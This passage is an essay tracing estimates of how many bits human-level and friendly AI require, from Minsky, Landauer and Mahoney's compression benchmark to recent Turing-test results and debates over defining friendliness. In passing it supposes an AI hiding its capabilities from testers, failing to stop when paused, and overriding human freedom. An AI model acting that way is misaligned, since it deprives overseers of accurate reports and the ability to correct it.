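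In a 1968 book, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million might be enough for a very great intelligence. By the time Freitas and Merkle asked him about it for *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), two projects had each collected about a million pieces of common sense. Minsky suspected that each collection was still at least ten times too small to match a poorly informed person. His new estimate was 10 to 100 million pieces of a few hundred bits each, which he put at a few hundred megabytes, small enough for a CD-ROM. That is close to Landauer's result, but Minsky's count for an ordinary person had grown at least a hundredfold since 1968.

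### Counting synapses

Counting synapses gives a much larger estimate. The brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of them, and at one bit each they would hold at least ten thousand times as many bits as Landauer's figure. Merkle preferred Landauer's figure because the brain is highly redundant and not every synapse necessarily adds to its memory.

The disagreement resembles the one between Moravec and Bostrom over the brain's speed. Landauer measured how much a person can show on a test, while a synapse count measures how much the tissue could hold if every connection stored a separate bit. An engineer copying the brain part by part would have to provide for all of that capacity, but Landauer's number seems to be the relevant one for a machine that only has to answer questions. Merkle concluded that a device with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed in 1988, if people knew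 how to organise it. A member of the Extropians' discussion list was still quoting the argument in June 2010, in *extropy-chat Digest, Vol 81, Issue 37*.

### Mahoney's argument from prediction

Merkle's condition, knowing how to organise the hardware, was the hard part. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, proposed text prediction as an approach, because he thought a machine that predicted text well enough could pass the Turing test. He later estimated that defining friendliness would take 10¹⁷ bits of information.

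His argument starts from a language model, meaning a program that gives a probability to every possible string of text. "Roses are red" should get a higher probability than "roses red are". Suppose that a machine's probabilities exactly match those of human conversation. When the judge asks a question q, the machine can work out how likely a person would be to give any answer a:

P(a given q) = P(q followed by a) / P(q)

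The machine then picks an answer at random with these probabilities. Its answers follow the same distribution as a person's, so the judge has no basis for telling the two apart. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in 2009, first assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one set of probabilities. It then drops this assumption, which only helps the machine, because a judge who expects people to differ will forgive small oddities.

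A machine can win the Turing test with the wrong probabilities. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney pointed out that a machine could always give the most likely answer, while real people sometimes give unlikely ones, so the judge could find the machine more human than the person. He concluded that perfect prediction is harder than passing the test.

Compression can measure how well a model predicts text. The best possible code for a string with probability P is log₂(1/P) bits long, so a character assigned probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a character assigned 1/16 takes four. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can use any model's predictions to compress a text to almost exactly this length. Dividing the compressed file's length in bits by the number of characters in the text gives bits per character, which is lower for better predictors.

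Mahoney argued that compression can test language understanding even though people, who understand language very well, can't compress text. He said people can do the difficult part, which is judging what is likely, but a decompressor must recalculate exactly the same probabilities to recover the text, which is easy for a computer and impossible for noisy neurons. He preferred compression to real Turing tests because it is quick and repeatable and needs no judges. He left open whether a machine could learn language from text alone, but he thought that anything a judge can test in words can also be learned in words, as a blind person learns that the sky is blue by being told.

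He took the human score from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Around 1950 Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage until they got it right. They were right the first time about 80 percent of the time. Shannon calculated from the number of guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The range is wide because a correct guess does not show how sure the guesser was. Mahoney later put the figure at about 1 bit, plus about 0.25 for capitals and punctuation, which Shannon had left out.

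### From thirty models to one gigabyte

For his dissertation, around 2000, Mahoney tried to work out how large a language model must be to reach the human score. His *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling* plots more than 30 published models, many of them compression programs, by size and bits per character. For size he used a lower bound, the length of the training text after the model had compressed it. A model that learned from 10⁸ characters and compressed them to 2 bits each would need at least 2 × 10⁸ bits.

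Larger models scored better, but even the best program in Mahoney's 1999 tests needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 for a Thomas Hardy novel, so he had to extend the trend to reach Shannon's range. The extended trend reached that range at 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of text, or about as many bits after compression. He noted that this agreed with Turing, and concluded that the problem was close to a solution. He also cautioned that the points came from many different designs, which made the trend hard to see, and that Shannon's range was uncertain.

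In 2006 Mahoney started a public benchmark that ranks programs by how far they can compress the first gigabyte of the English Wikipedia. He gave three reasons for that size. At one bit per character, a gigabyte of text would shrink to 10⁹ bits, the amount of memory Turing predicted. Landauer had estimated human memory at 10⁹ bits. A person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening gets through about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime.

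The last of these is roughly right. Three hours a day at 150 words a minute is 27,000 words, or about 160,000 characters, which adds up to 4 × 10⁹ characters in 70 years and a little over 10⁹ by the age of 20.

Mahoney also had two arguments against a larger file. A program with one gigabyte of memory would have to discard what it had learned from the earlier parts. More importantly, he thought too much text would produce worse models. People can judge a sentence they have never seen by applying rules of grammar and meaning, but a program with enough text could just count how often the sentence had occurred.

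### Prediction did lead to the Turing test

Mahoney was right that text prediction could lead to machines that pass the Turing test. Language models, which developers first train to predict text, have since passed it in the form Turing described, with a judge questioning a person and a machine side by side.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the experiments in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) at the University of California, San Diego, with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then decided which was the person. Some models were given only background facts and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who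 uses slang and knows internet culture. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine.

| System | Games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
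| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

These results come from 1,023 games, in which a machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50 percent. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored 69 percent among the students and 76 percent on Prolific, while Llama scored 45 percent among the students and 65 percent on Prolific. A later version of the study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5 also passed.

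*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's 70 percent was a forecast for about the year 2000, not the pass mark. He predicted that interrogators would be right at most 70 percent of the time. Without personas, Llama and GPT-4.5 met that forecast about 25 years late, with interrogators right in 62 percent of games against Llama and 64 percent against GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent also fits Mahoney's 1999 description of a machine that matches the judge's idea of a person better than real people do. The interrogators mostly made small talk and judged by style. Few wrote something strange or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions, but they did better when they did. Jones and Bergen also found that lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable signs of a person. Turing had foreseen a version of this problem and expected the machine to make deliberate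 arithmetic mistakes.

The test covers only a short conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, from conversation to estimating colours. They describe the gap between people and AI as narrowing rather than closed.

### The score was a poor finishing line

Bits per character was a much worse guide to when a machine would pass the Turing test. In July 2009, sixteen years before Jones and Bergen's result, the best program on Mahoney's list compressed the gigabyte to 128 million bytes, including the decompressor. That is 1.02 bits per character, well inside Shannon's human range, but the program relied on a dictionary made for this one file and could not hold a conversation.

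Part of the problem is the file, which contains a lot of easily compressed Wikipedia formatting code. Mahoney noted that nobody had measured how well people can predict it. An average over all characters is also a crude measure, because most letters finish a word that has already begun and only a few depend on whether the writer is making sense.

Yuxi Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, shows how small a difference can matter, using a framework by the researchers Barnett and Besiroglu. Imagine a perfect judge who knows exactly how likely a person and a machine are to write each token. With every token the odds shift a little, and the judge decides when they reach ten to one:

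tokens needed ≈ ln 10 / (L − L∞)

L is the model's average prediction error per token, and L∞ is the part that no model can remove, because people are somewhat unpredictable. Halving the difference between them doubles how long the machine can converse before a judge identifies it. Liu estimated the difference for GPT-4 at 0.14 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), which means a perfect judge could identify the machine after about 16 tokens. Liu also estimated that real judges need 5 to 14 times as many tokens, or roughly 80 to 230.

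At 4.5 characters per token, GPT-4's difference is about 0.045 bits per character. Shannon's range is 0.7 bits per character wide, about fifteen times as large, so a score within that range could not show whether a program was ready.

The human score at predicting text was also the wrong target. Liu mentions a 2022 experiment that seems to show GPT-3 predicted text better than people do, yet judges in three-party Turing tests correctly identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time. A reader guessing the next word of someone else's book doesn't know what the author is about to say, so a machine can match the reader and still write much less convincingly than the author.

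By January 2024 the best score on the benchmark had improved to about 0.86 bits per character, from a program that used a small neural network of the same general type as today's language models. Tsai (2026) used large language models to compress the file to 8.5 percent of its size, or 0.68 bits per character, although such models were probably trained on much of Wikipedia. Tsai's best "adjusted" rate, a measure that normally counts the size of the model too, was about 18 percent, or 1.4 bits per character. The benchmark was meant to encourage programs of this kind, but Mahoney's rules count the size of the decompressor so that nobody can hide a copy of the file in it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 is a thousand times as large as the file, so it could not compete under those rules.

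### Five orders of magnitude more text

Mahoney's estimate of how much text a machine would need was far too low. Kimi K2 was trained on 1.55 × 10¹³ tokens, or about 7 × 10¹³ characters. That is 70,000 times the gigabyte he estimated, and 7,000 times the top of the range in his dissertation. Small models are trained on about as much. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

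The same researchers found one reason why a gigabyte is too little. They trained hundreds of models on collections of text of different sizes. When a collection fit in a model's memory, the model memorized individual passages. Its predictions of new text began to improve only when the collection outgrew its memory, presumably because it then had to save space by learning patterns that many passages share. Compressed to one bit per character, Mahoney's gigabyte would fit in a model with about 300 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K2 has. Mahoney had feared that more text would let programs rely on memorization, but large neural networks do so when they have too little text.

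A person learns from a gigabyte without simply memorising it, so this can't be the whole explanation. People also learn through their senses. Freitas and Merkle cite an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁸ bits for everything the brain takes in over a lifetime, thousands of times as much as Kimi K2's training text at eight bits per character. But Turing's paper cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to show that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow. She learned to write books, so abundant sights and sounds can hardly be essential.

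Evolution also gave people a head start, and brains may learn more efficiently. The models learn more than any person does, including many languages, sciences and programming languages. It is unclear how much each of these differences contributes. Mahoney's lifetime of reading was a reasonable estimate of what people need, but he had no evidence that a machine would learn as efficiently. Developers also use trillions of tokens because more text keeps making their models better, so 1.55 × 10¹³ tokens were enough for Kimi K2, but the minimum for passing a Turing test could be much lower.

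### Memory and what a parameter holds

The estimate of 10⁹ bits of memory also looks too low, but by less. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, close to the bottom of the range from synapse counts. But file sizes and synapse counts measure capacity, while Landauer measured information that people had kept, so the fair comparison is with how much information the parameters hold.

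Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by using random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can do well only by memorising. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers trained small models on more and more strings until the total memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the space for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra space went unused.

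Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts and gives an overall range of 2 to 4. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of parameters added to a finished model and measured 2 bits for one model, which may be an underestimate. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 when models memorised random labels. These results agree well enough for a Fermi estimate, and 3.6 is a generous choice.

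| What is counted | Bits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of a language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 10⁷ |
| Turing's guess for the imitation game | 10⁹ |
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | 10⁹ |
| A model with 8 billion parameters, at 3.6 bits each | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.1, which passed with a persona, at 3.6 bits each | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Kimi K2, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 4 × 10¹² |
| Synapses, at one bit each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |

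Llama 3.1 can hold about 1,500 times as much information as Turing thought necessary, and Kimi K2 nearly 4,000 times as much. Some of this capacity stores knowledge that no single person has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, roughly Kimi K2's size, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. A machine would need very few of those facts to pass for one person in a five-minute chat.

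Mahoney's dissertation assumed that a model needs at least enough memory to hold its training text in compressed form. Language models are now trained on far more text than that. At 0.7 bits per character, Kimi K2's training text would compress to about 5 × 10¹³ bits, more than ten times what its parameters can hold. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio is well over a thousand. These models keep what is useful for prediction and lose most of the rest, as people do.

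### What small models say for the old figure

The best argument for Turing's estimate of 10⁹ bits comes from small models. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation, to teach it skills it would have struggled to learn from raw text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from its much larger R1, that beat GPT-4o on standard tests of competition mathematics. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the small model holds 3 to 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is within a factor of ten of Turing's guess and about the same as Minsky's CD-ROM.

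Mathematics is a narrow skill, and a high score in it does not show that the model could pass for a person. The model stores far fewer facts than a large one, and an interrogator might quickly notice the gaps or mistake them for human ignorance. But the result makes it plausible that a few billion bits could be enough to play the imitation game well, if somebody could find the right ones.

Distillation does not support Mahoney's estimate of a gigabyte of text. DeepSeek started with a small model already trained on trillions of tokens, then trained it further on answers from R1, which had itself been trained on trillions of tokens.

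## How long the program would be

Yudkowsky thought the more interesting question was how much code somebody would have to write, which estimates of storage don't settle. Nobody could measure a program for human-level intelligence, because none existed. But the brain grows from DNA, and biologists knew roughly how long human DNA is.

### Five megabytes

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, so each carries two bits. The human genome has about three billion of them:

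3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

In his SL4 message of 11 April 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that 2 percent of the genome is useful and that 30 percent of the useful part specifies the brain:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 20 million base pairs = 5 megabytes

He then shared this out among the parts of the cortex. Anatomists distinguish about 52 areas on each side, or 104 in all, and some of these contain half a dozen smaller patches called maps. Yudkowsky gave every area six maps and every map 40 modules, each a piece of biological machinery with its own job:

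104 areas × 6 maps × 40 modules ≈ 25,000 modules

20 million base pairs / 25,000 modules = 800 base pairs, or 200 bytes, per module

That is enough DNA to describe one fairly small protein. Yudkowsky supposed that the brain's structure is mostly repetitive below the level of the module, so that a gene's "code" is stored once and used in many places. If so, a few megabytes could organise 20 billion neurons.

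The number of modules is the weakest part of the calculation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he believed in modules, and his figures for them are inconsistent. He estimated that a map has 800 of the small columns of cells that make up the cortex, but he later assumed that each module has 100 columns. A map would then have only 8 modules, for a total of 5,000 modules of 1,000 bytes each. The program would still be five megabytes, because that figure comes from the genome alone.

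Yudkowsky estimated that if AI software resembled the brain's, programmers would face 600 major subprojects and 25,000 "function points", a software industry measure of how much a program does. He then dropped the analogy and expected general intelligence to need 15 to 40 separate systems, rather than the brain's 100 or so, with 50 to 200 subprojects. He thought the brain's anatomy gave little guidance about how much each subproject would involve, so he gave no final estimate of the length of an AI's code. A year later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) still expected many specialised parts and described intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of interdependent processes.

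### Kurzweil's 23 million bytes

Kurzweil made a similar estimate in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He began with a genome of 800 million bytes and removed the repetition, such as a sequence called Alu that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. That left 23 million bytes, which he noted was smaller than Microsoft Word. By 2010 he was estimating instead that the genome compresses to 50 million bytes and that half of that is for the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

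Removing repetition can't shrink the genome that much, because the best programs for compressing DNA still need about 1.6 bits per base pair, which leaves some 600 megabytes. Getting down to 50 requires discarding most of the genome as useless, as Yudkowsky did. Comparisons between species have since suggested that natural selection preserves 5 to 10 percent of human DNA, or roughly 40 to 75 megabytes. Kurzweil's 50 megabytes falls within that range, although he gave the wrong reason for it. Yudkowsky's 2 percent was probably too low. If 30 to 50 percent of the preserved DNA is for the brain, the estimate becomes 10 to 40 megabytes.

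Dividing the genome between brain and body is doubtful, since many genes work in both. Anyone who distrusts these fractions can use the whole genome, 750 megabytes, as an upper bound.

### From the genome to an AI

Kurzweil and others used these figures to argue that because the genome builds the brain, the brain's design must fit in the genome, and so an AI as capable as a brain needs a design no longer than the genome.

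"Design" here means something close to algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. An object that looks extremely complicated is simple by this measure if a short program can generate it.

The brain looks more complicated than the genome. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) calculates that a table with one bit for every possible link between neurons would take 10²² bits. A list of only the links that exist would take 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits, about a million times what the genome can hold. Some animals' genomes are large enough to hold such a list. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in largely the same way in every worm of an inbred strain. Naming one of 302 neurons takes 9 bits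 and each synapse links two neurons, so a full list needs about 7,000 × 18 bits, or 16 kilobytes, while the worm's genome holds about 25 megabytes.

The human genome can't list the brain's connections, so it has to supply rules for making them. Neuroscientists have drawn opposite conclusions from this. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"* concludes that the brain must be far simpler than its wiring suggests, because no object can be more complex than the program and data that define it. A full map of the connections would then be hugely redundant. *Lost in translation* compares the 6 × 10⁹ bits of the genome with at least 10¹⁴ bits in the brain, calls the difference an "information chasm", and concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person.

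These conclusions are compatible. The genome limits the complexity of what all people inherit, and chance and experience supply the rest. But an AI developer who relies on the genome argument has to assume that the shared part is what makes people intelligent.

### A genome needs a cell to read it

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers attacked the argument. "The genome is not the program; it's the data", he wrote. In his view, the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain. Biologists couldn't read its function from its sequence and had to find out by experiment how it interacts with other proteins.

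Myers calculated that Kurzweil would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes. This is unfair because it applies the whole genome's compression ratio to a single gene with little repetition to remove. Uncompressed, the protein's 184 amino acids take 6 bits each, or 138 bytes in total. Myers's objection doesn't depend on this number, though, because a few bytes can have a complicated effect if a complicated machine reads them.

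The same problem arises in programming. The comments on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, a LessWrong essay that calls people simpler than Microsoft Word, discuss a version of Tetris that fits in 6.5 kilobytes. One commenter pointed out that 6.5 kilobytes is enough only for somebody who already has the right console, and that an engineer who had never seen the console would need tens of megabytes of documentation. Another commenter doubted that lizard DNA in a human egg would produce a lizard.

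The best reply in the thread uses Minecraft, a game that generates a landscape from a starting number, or seed. Suppose a player wants a useful arrangement of blocks that takes 100 bits to specify. The player would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it at a chosen spot. The program that turns seeds into landscapes is complicated, but its complexity is unrelated to what the player wants. Protein folding is also hard to simulate, and it doesn't favour any particular design either.

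For example, the brain has a connection that makes a malnourished animal burn less energy keeping warm. Chemically, this connection is no more likely than a useless one that gives the animal goosebumps, so some stretch of DNA must specify it. People have only about 25,000 genes for the whole body, which limits how many such details their DNA can specify.

The cell's machinery also evolved, so it may well make useful designs shorter to write. Another commenter answered that the human genome, unlike Word, is "self-hosting" because it contains the instructions for the machinery that reads it. Its length therefore already includes the instructions behind any advantage that machinery gives.

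## How many bits it takes to define friendliness

The size of the genome limits how long the design of a brain can be, but kind and cruel people have much the same genome. Even if a program for intelligence were short, the builders of a Friendly AI would also have to define what it should do. In October 2009, two members of the SL4 mailing list argued about how long that definition would be. One estimated 10¹⁷ bits, and the other hoped for 10⁵.

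### Ten million bits for each person

Luke Griffiths, a programmer, posted a to-do list for building a safe AI. The builders would write down the requirements for friendliness, develop automated tests of friendliness and intelligence, and then revise prototypes until one passed both. Mahoney (2009), in *to-do list for strong, nice AI*, replied that no one could write the requirements or develop either kind of test.

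He defined a friendly AI as one that does what people want and settles conflicts as an ideal market without secrets would. A full definition would then have to describe what everyone wants and how much they want it. What people want depends on what they know, so it would have to describe that too. He guessed that each person knows about 10⁷ bits that nobody else knows:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁷ bits each = 10¹⁷ bits

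That is 12.5 million gigabytes. The inputs are reasonable for a Fermi estimate. The world had just under 7 billion people. Landauer thought a person remembers 10⁹ bits, and 10⁷ is 1 percent of that, so Mahoney was in effect assuming that other people share the remaining 99 percent. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, a person would need about three months of waking life to memorize 10⁷ bits.

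The weak step is assuming that a definition must contain everything it depends on. A tax law defines what every citizen owes without listing anybody's income, because the collector can look up the incomes. A definition of friendliness might likewise leave the AI to find out what people know and want.

Mahoney's objections to the tests did not depend on the bit count. He argued that a test of friendliness is worthless unless the tester is already known to be friendly, since the tester might lie, and that nobody can grade an intelligence test without being smarter than whoever takes it. Griffiths answered that anyone can encrypt a message with RSA, a widely used encryption method, and ask the AI to find the private key. Setting the problem and checking the answer take far less computing than breaking the encryption.

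Mahoney asked what would happen if the AI said that it needed 10¹⁰⁰ years because no faster method exists. The tester couldn't tell whether that was true. Griffiths was right about tests in which the AI produces a solution, but a claim that it can't do something is much harder to check, and a dangerous AI might have reasons to hide what it can do.

Griffiths thought a 10¹⁷-bit definition of friendliness was plainly impossible to write. He wanted one of about 10⁵ bits, roughly the length he thought people could manage, and said that 10² would be wishful thinking. If no short definition existed, he thought people should accept that they could not build a friendly AI and start "saying our prayers". He had not estimated the length of any definition.

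### Pointing at brains

Griffiths also suggested a way to shorten the definition. Programmers often need only an object's interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the responses it returns, and can leave its inner workings to somebody else. For example, a program can get a date from a calendar without any information about how the calendar stores it. By analogy, an AI might need only a reliable way to find out what people want, rather than a copy of what is in their heads.

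Mahoney had already half conceded this when he called his own one-line definition "cheating" because it pointed to human brains instead of describing what they contain. That criticism holds if the AI has no access to people, since it would need the contents in advance. But an AI that can watch people and ask them questions can learn the contents from them.

A month later, Griffiths argued that many different settings of a neural network can produce the same behaviour, so describing the behaviour should take less information than the network can store. In *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, Mahoney (2009) replied that his figure of 10⁹ bits for a brain already counted only differences in behaviour, though the brain needs 10¹⁵ synapses to produce them. But he accepted that a brain able to pass the Turing test might take fewer bits to build than a copy of a particular person's brain. The same may be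 true of friendliness. If many different futures would suit people well, an AI could aim for one of them without a complete record of everybody's wishes.

The most developed pointer of the period was Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where those wishes strongly agreed.

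Where the wishes were too confused or unpredictable, the young AI would leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky also meant the procedure only as a starting point. If humanity's extrapolated wish was for some other arrangement, the AI would replace the procedure with that. The programmers would therefore not have to answer every moral question correctly at the first attempt, though they would have to get the procedure nearly right.

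In this scheme the programmers write the procedure and human brains supply most of the content. Yudkowsky didn't estimate the procedure's length in bits. His essay is about 100,000 characters long. At one bit per character, that is the 10⁵ bits Griffiths wanted, but the essay is a sketch, not a program. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless to write the procedure as ordinary software, and assumed that the programmers would teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

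Mahoney thought that coherent extrapolated volition, like his own definition, was flawed because it did not define "human". An AI would have to know whether to count embryos, animals, terminally ill people in a coma, and future mixtures of people and software as human. He believed these questions have no correct answers, only opinions based on culture.

This objection is serious, but it has little to do with the definition's length. Twenty yes-or-no decisions about whom to count would add only 20 bits. A six-digit safe combination is also about 20 bits long, and knowing its length doesn't help anyone open the safe.

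The programmers would also have to choose how far to extrapolate a person's wishes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. With enough extra knowledge, the hunter-gatherer might come to want something like what the computer scientist wants. The programmers would have to decide whether the AI was still serving the hunter-gatherer at that point, and a shorter or longer description of the procedure would not help them decide.

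### Why a short list of rules would fail

Yudkowsky preferred a pointer because he thought any short list of moral rules would leave out most of what people care about. He supposed that human psychology has hundreds of separate drives. Even if ten commandments captured ten of them perfectly, the AI would ignore the others and might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. He also argued that such commandments make sense only to humans, who fill in the gaps with feelings they share.

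People in the field call this idea the complexity of value. The page *Complexity of value* on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment, applies it to an AI that must behave well without learning anything further from people. The goals of such an AI would have to contain a large amount of information. The thesis rules out only solutions that are both simple and "non-meta". A meta solution refers back to people, as coherent extrapolated volition does. The thesis is therefore consistent with both Mahoney's view that a complete description would be long and Griffiths's hope for a short pointer.

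Arbital supports the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. If the list were reduced to happiness, a powerful AI might not preserve the other items. Freedom and friendship both make people happier, but the AI could find more direct methods, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum pleasure.

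Arbital also argues from counting that human values are unlikely to have a short description. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes. (The true share is below 1 in 10²³, because ten bytes is 80 bits.) This is correct for random strings, but human values aren't random. Evolution and culture produced them, and other products of evolution and culture, such as English text, compress well. The values people inherit must also fit in the genome, which holds only 6 × 10⁹ bits. The failure of past simplifications, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, is better evidence that a few lines would not be enough.

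A related claim, the fragility of value, matters more for safety. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares human values to a telephone number, because getting nine of the ten digits right does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. A ten-digit number contains only 33 bits, so a definition can be short and still fail if any part of it is wrong. A very long definition that worked tolerably well despite a few mistakes would be much safer to attempt.

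One commenter on the Arbital page doubted that the exact degree of complexity matters. The commenter argued that people need an AI they can correct unless they are sure enough of what they want to commit to it irrevocably, and that this would be true even if everyone was certain they wanted only diamonds. The reply was that complexity still matters if even a modest request, such as painting all cars pink, is hard to state safely. An AI given that request might fill the galaxy with pink cars, or fail to stop when somebody pressed the pause button.

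### How much longer a friendly mind would be

Members of LessWrong approached the number differently, by asking how short a description of a superintelligence could be. One suggested a program that goes through every possible program in order and tests each one with hard questions until it finds a superintelligence. The search and the questions might take less than a megabyte, or 8 × 10⁶ bits, and the shortest description would then be no longer than that.

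To find a friendly superintelligence, the program would also need a test of friendliness:

length of a friendly AI ≤ search + test of intelligence + test of friendliness

If the test of friendliness takes 10⁵ bits, as Griffiths hoped, it adds about 1 percent to the megabyte. If it takes Mahoney's 10¹⁷, the friendly AI's description could be about ten billion times as long as that of an AI without the test. The formula doesn't help to choose between the two estimates, because the disputed number is one of its inputs.

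The participants could not agree on an upper limit either. One proposed the total information in all human brains. Another objected that this would not be enough, because the program also needs a rule for turning the contents of brains into a goal. A third thought the AI only had to know how to recognise human beings, and could then infer their preferences. Somebody suggested the complexity of a single "averaged" brain, but another member replied that he would rather destroy an AI based on one than switch it on. Nobody had a satisfactory way to combine the wishes of different people.

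The search program also shows that a task with a short description can be very hard to carry out. The program itself is short, but running it would take more time than the universe has. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Complexity and Intelligence*. A program that simulates the laws of physics might produce the whole universe from 500 bits. Describing only the Earth would take far more bits, because the program would also have to specify where in that universe to look.

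Arbital describes a program that reruns evolution until it produces a species resembling humanity, then adopts that species' values. The program might be tiny, but it would need an impossible amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

### A quadrillion dollars

Mahoney did not think that the lack of a definition would stop anyone. He expected people to find another way to build AI because the reward for doing so was $1 quadrillion, or 10¹⁵ dollars. In his 2009 message to Griffiths, Mahoney derived this by dividing the value of all human labour by the interest rate, which is the standard way to price an income that continues forever. He left out the inputs, but these would work:

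$50 trillion a year / 0.05 = $1,000 trillion = $1 quadrillion

The world economy produced about $60 trillion in 2009, so $50 trillion is a high estimate for labour alone. But $35 trillion at 3.5 percent interest gives the same answer.

Mahoney reached the same total in 2013 by a different route. Most of it was now the cost of collecting a gigabit (10⁹ bits) of knowledge from each person, as fast as people can speak or type, he recalled in *The Future of AI* (2025). Clark (2017) listed the requirements from Mahoney's essay on the cost of AI in *Issue 28* of the newsletter *Import AI*. To replace all human labour, the system would need 10²⁶ operations per second and 10²⁵ bits of memory, and would collect knowledge from each person at 7 bits per second. For 10¹⁰ people, that is 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹⁵ bits per person. The first figure is close to Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's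 speed, and the second is close to the top of the range from synapse counts.

At 7 bits per second, the collection would take each person about 20 years of full-time work:

10⁹ bits / 7 bits per second ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 40,000 hours

For 7 billion people, $1 quadrillion would pay for this at about $3.60 an hour, which is plausible as a worldwide average wage.

One total is a benefit and the other a cost, so their agreement does not make either more reliable. If both were right, automating the economy would barely break even. The cost is also much lower if the system collects from each person only what nobody else knows. With the 10⁷ bits per person that Mahoney had assumed in 2009, the cost at the same wage is $10 trillion, a hundredth of the benefit.

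Developers of language models avoided the cost of dictation by using text that people had already written. Kimi K2's training text compresses to about 5 × 10¹³ bits, a two-thousandth of Mahoney's 10¹⁷. The text omits much that nobody has written down, such as what a particular person wants for dinner, but a model can get that information from the person when it matters. In 2025 Mahoney suggested that his estimate might now be obvious, since three years of AI had not noticeably affected the job market. This is weak evidence for the estimate, because companies may be slow to reorganise their work.

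### What the reader already knows

The 10¹⁷ bits are the length of a definition for a reader that knows nothing. A more useful measure here is conditional complexity, written K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. For example, a long article in the English Wikipedia may contain 10⁵ bits, but someone who already has all 7 million articles needs only 23 bits to identify it.

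An AI that could run a company or take over a country would have to know a great deal about people whatever its goals were. Its builders need that knowledge to make it capable, so they should not count it as part of the price of making it friendly:

bits for a friendly AI ≈ bits of knowledge about the world + bits for the goal, given that knowledge

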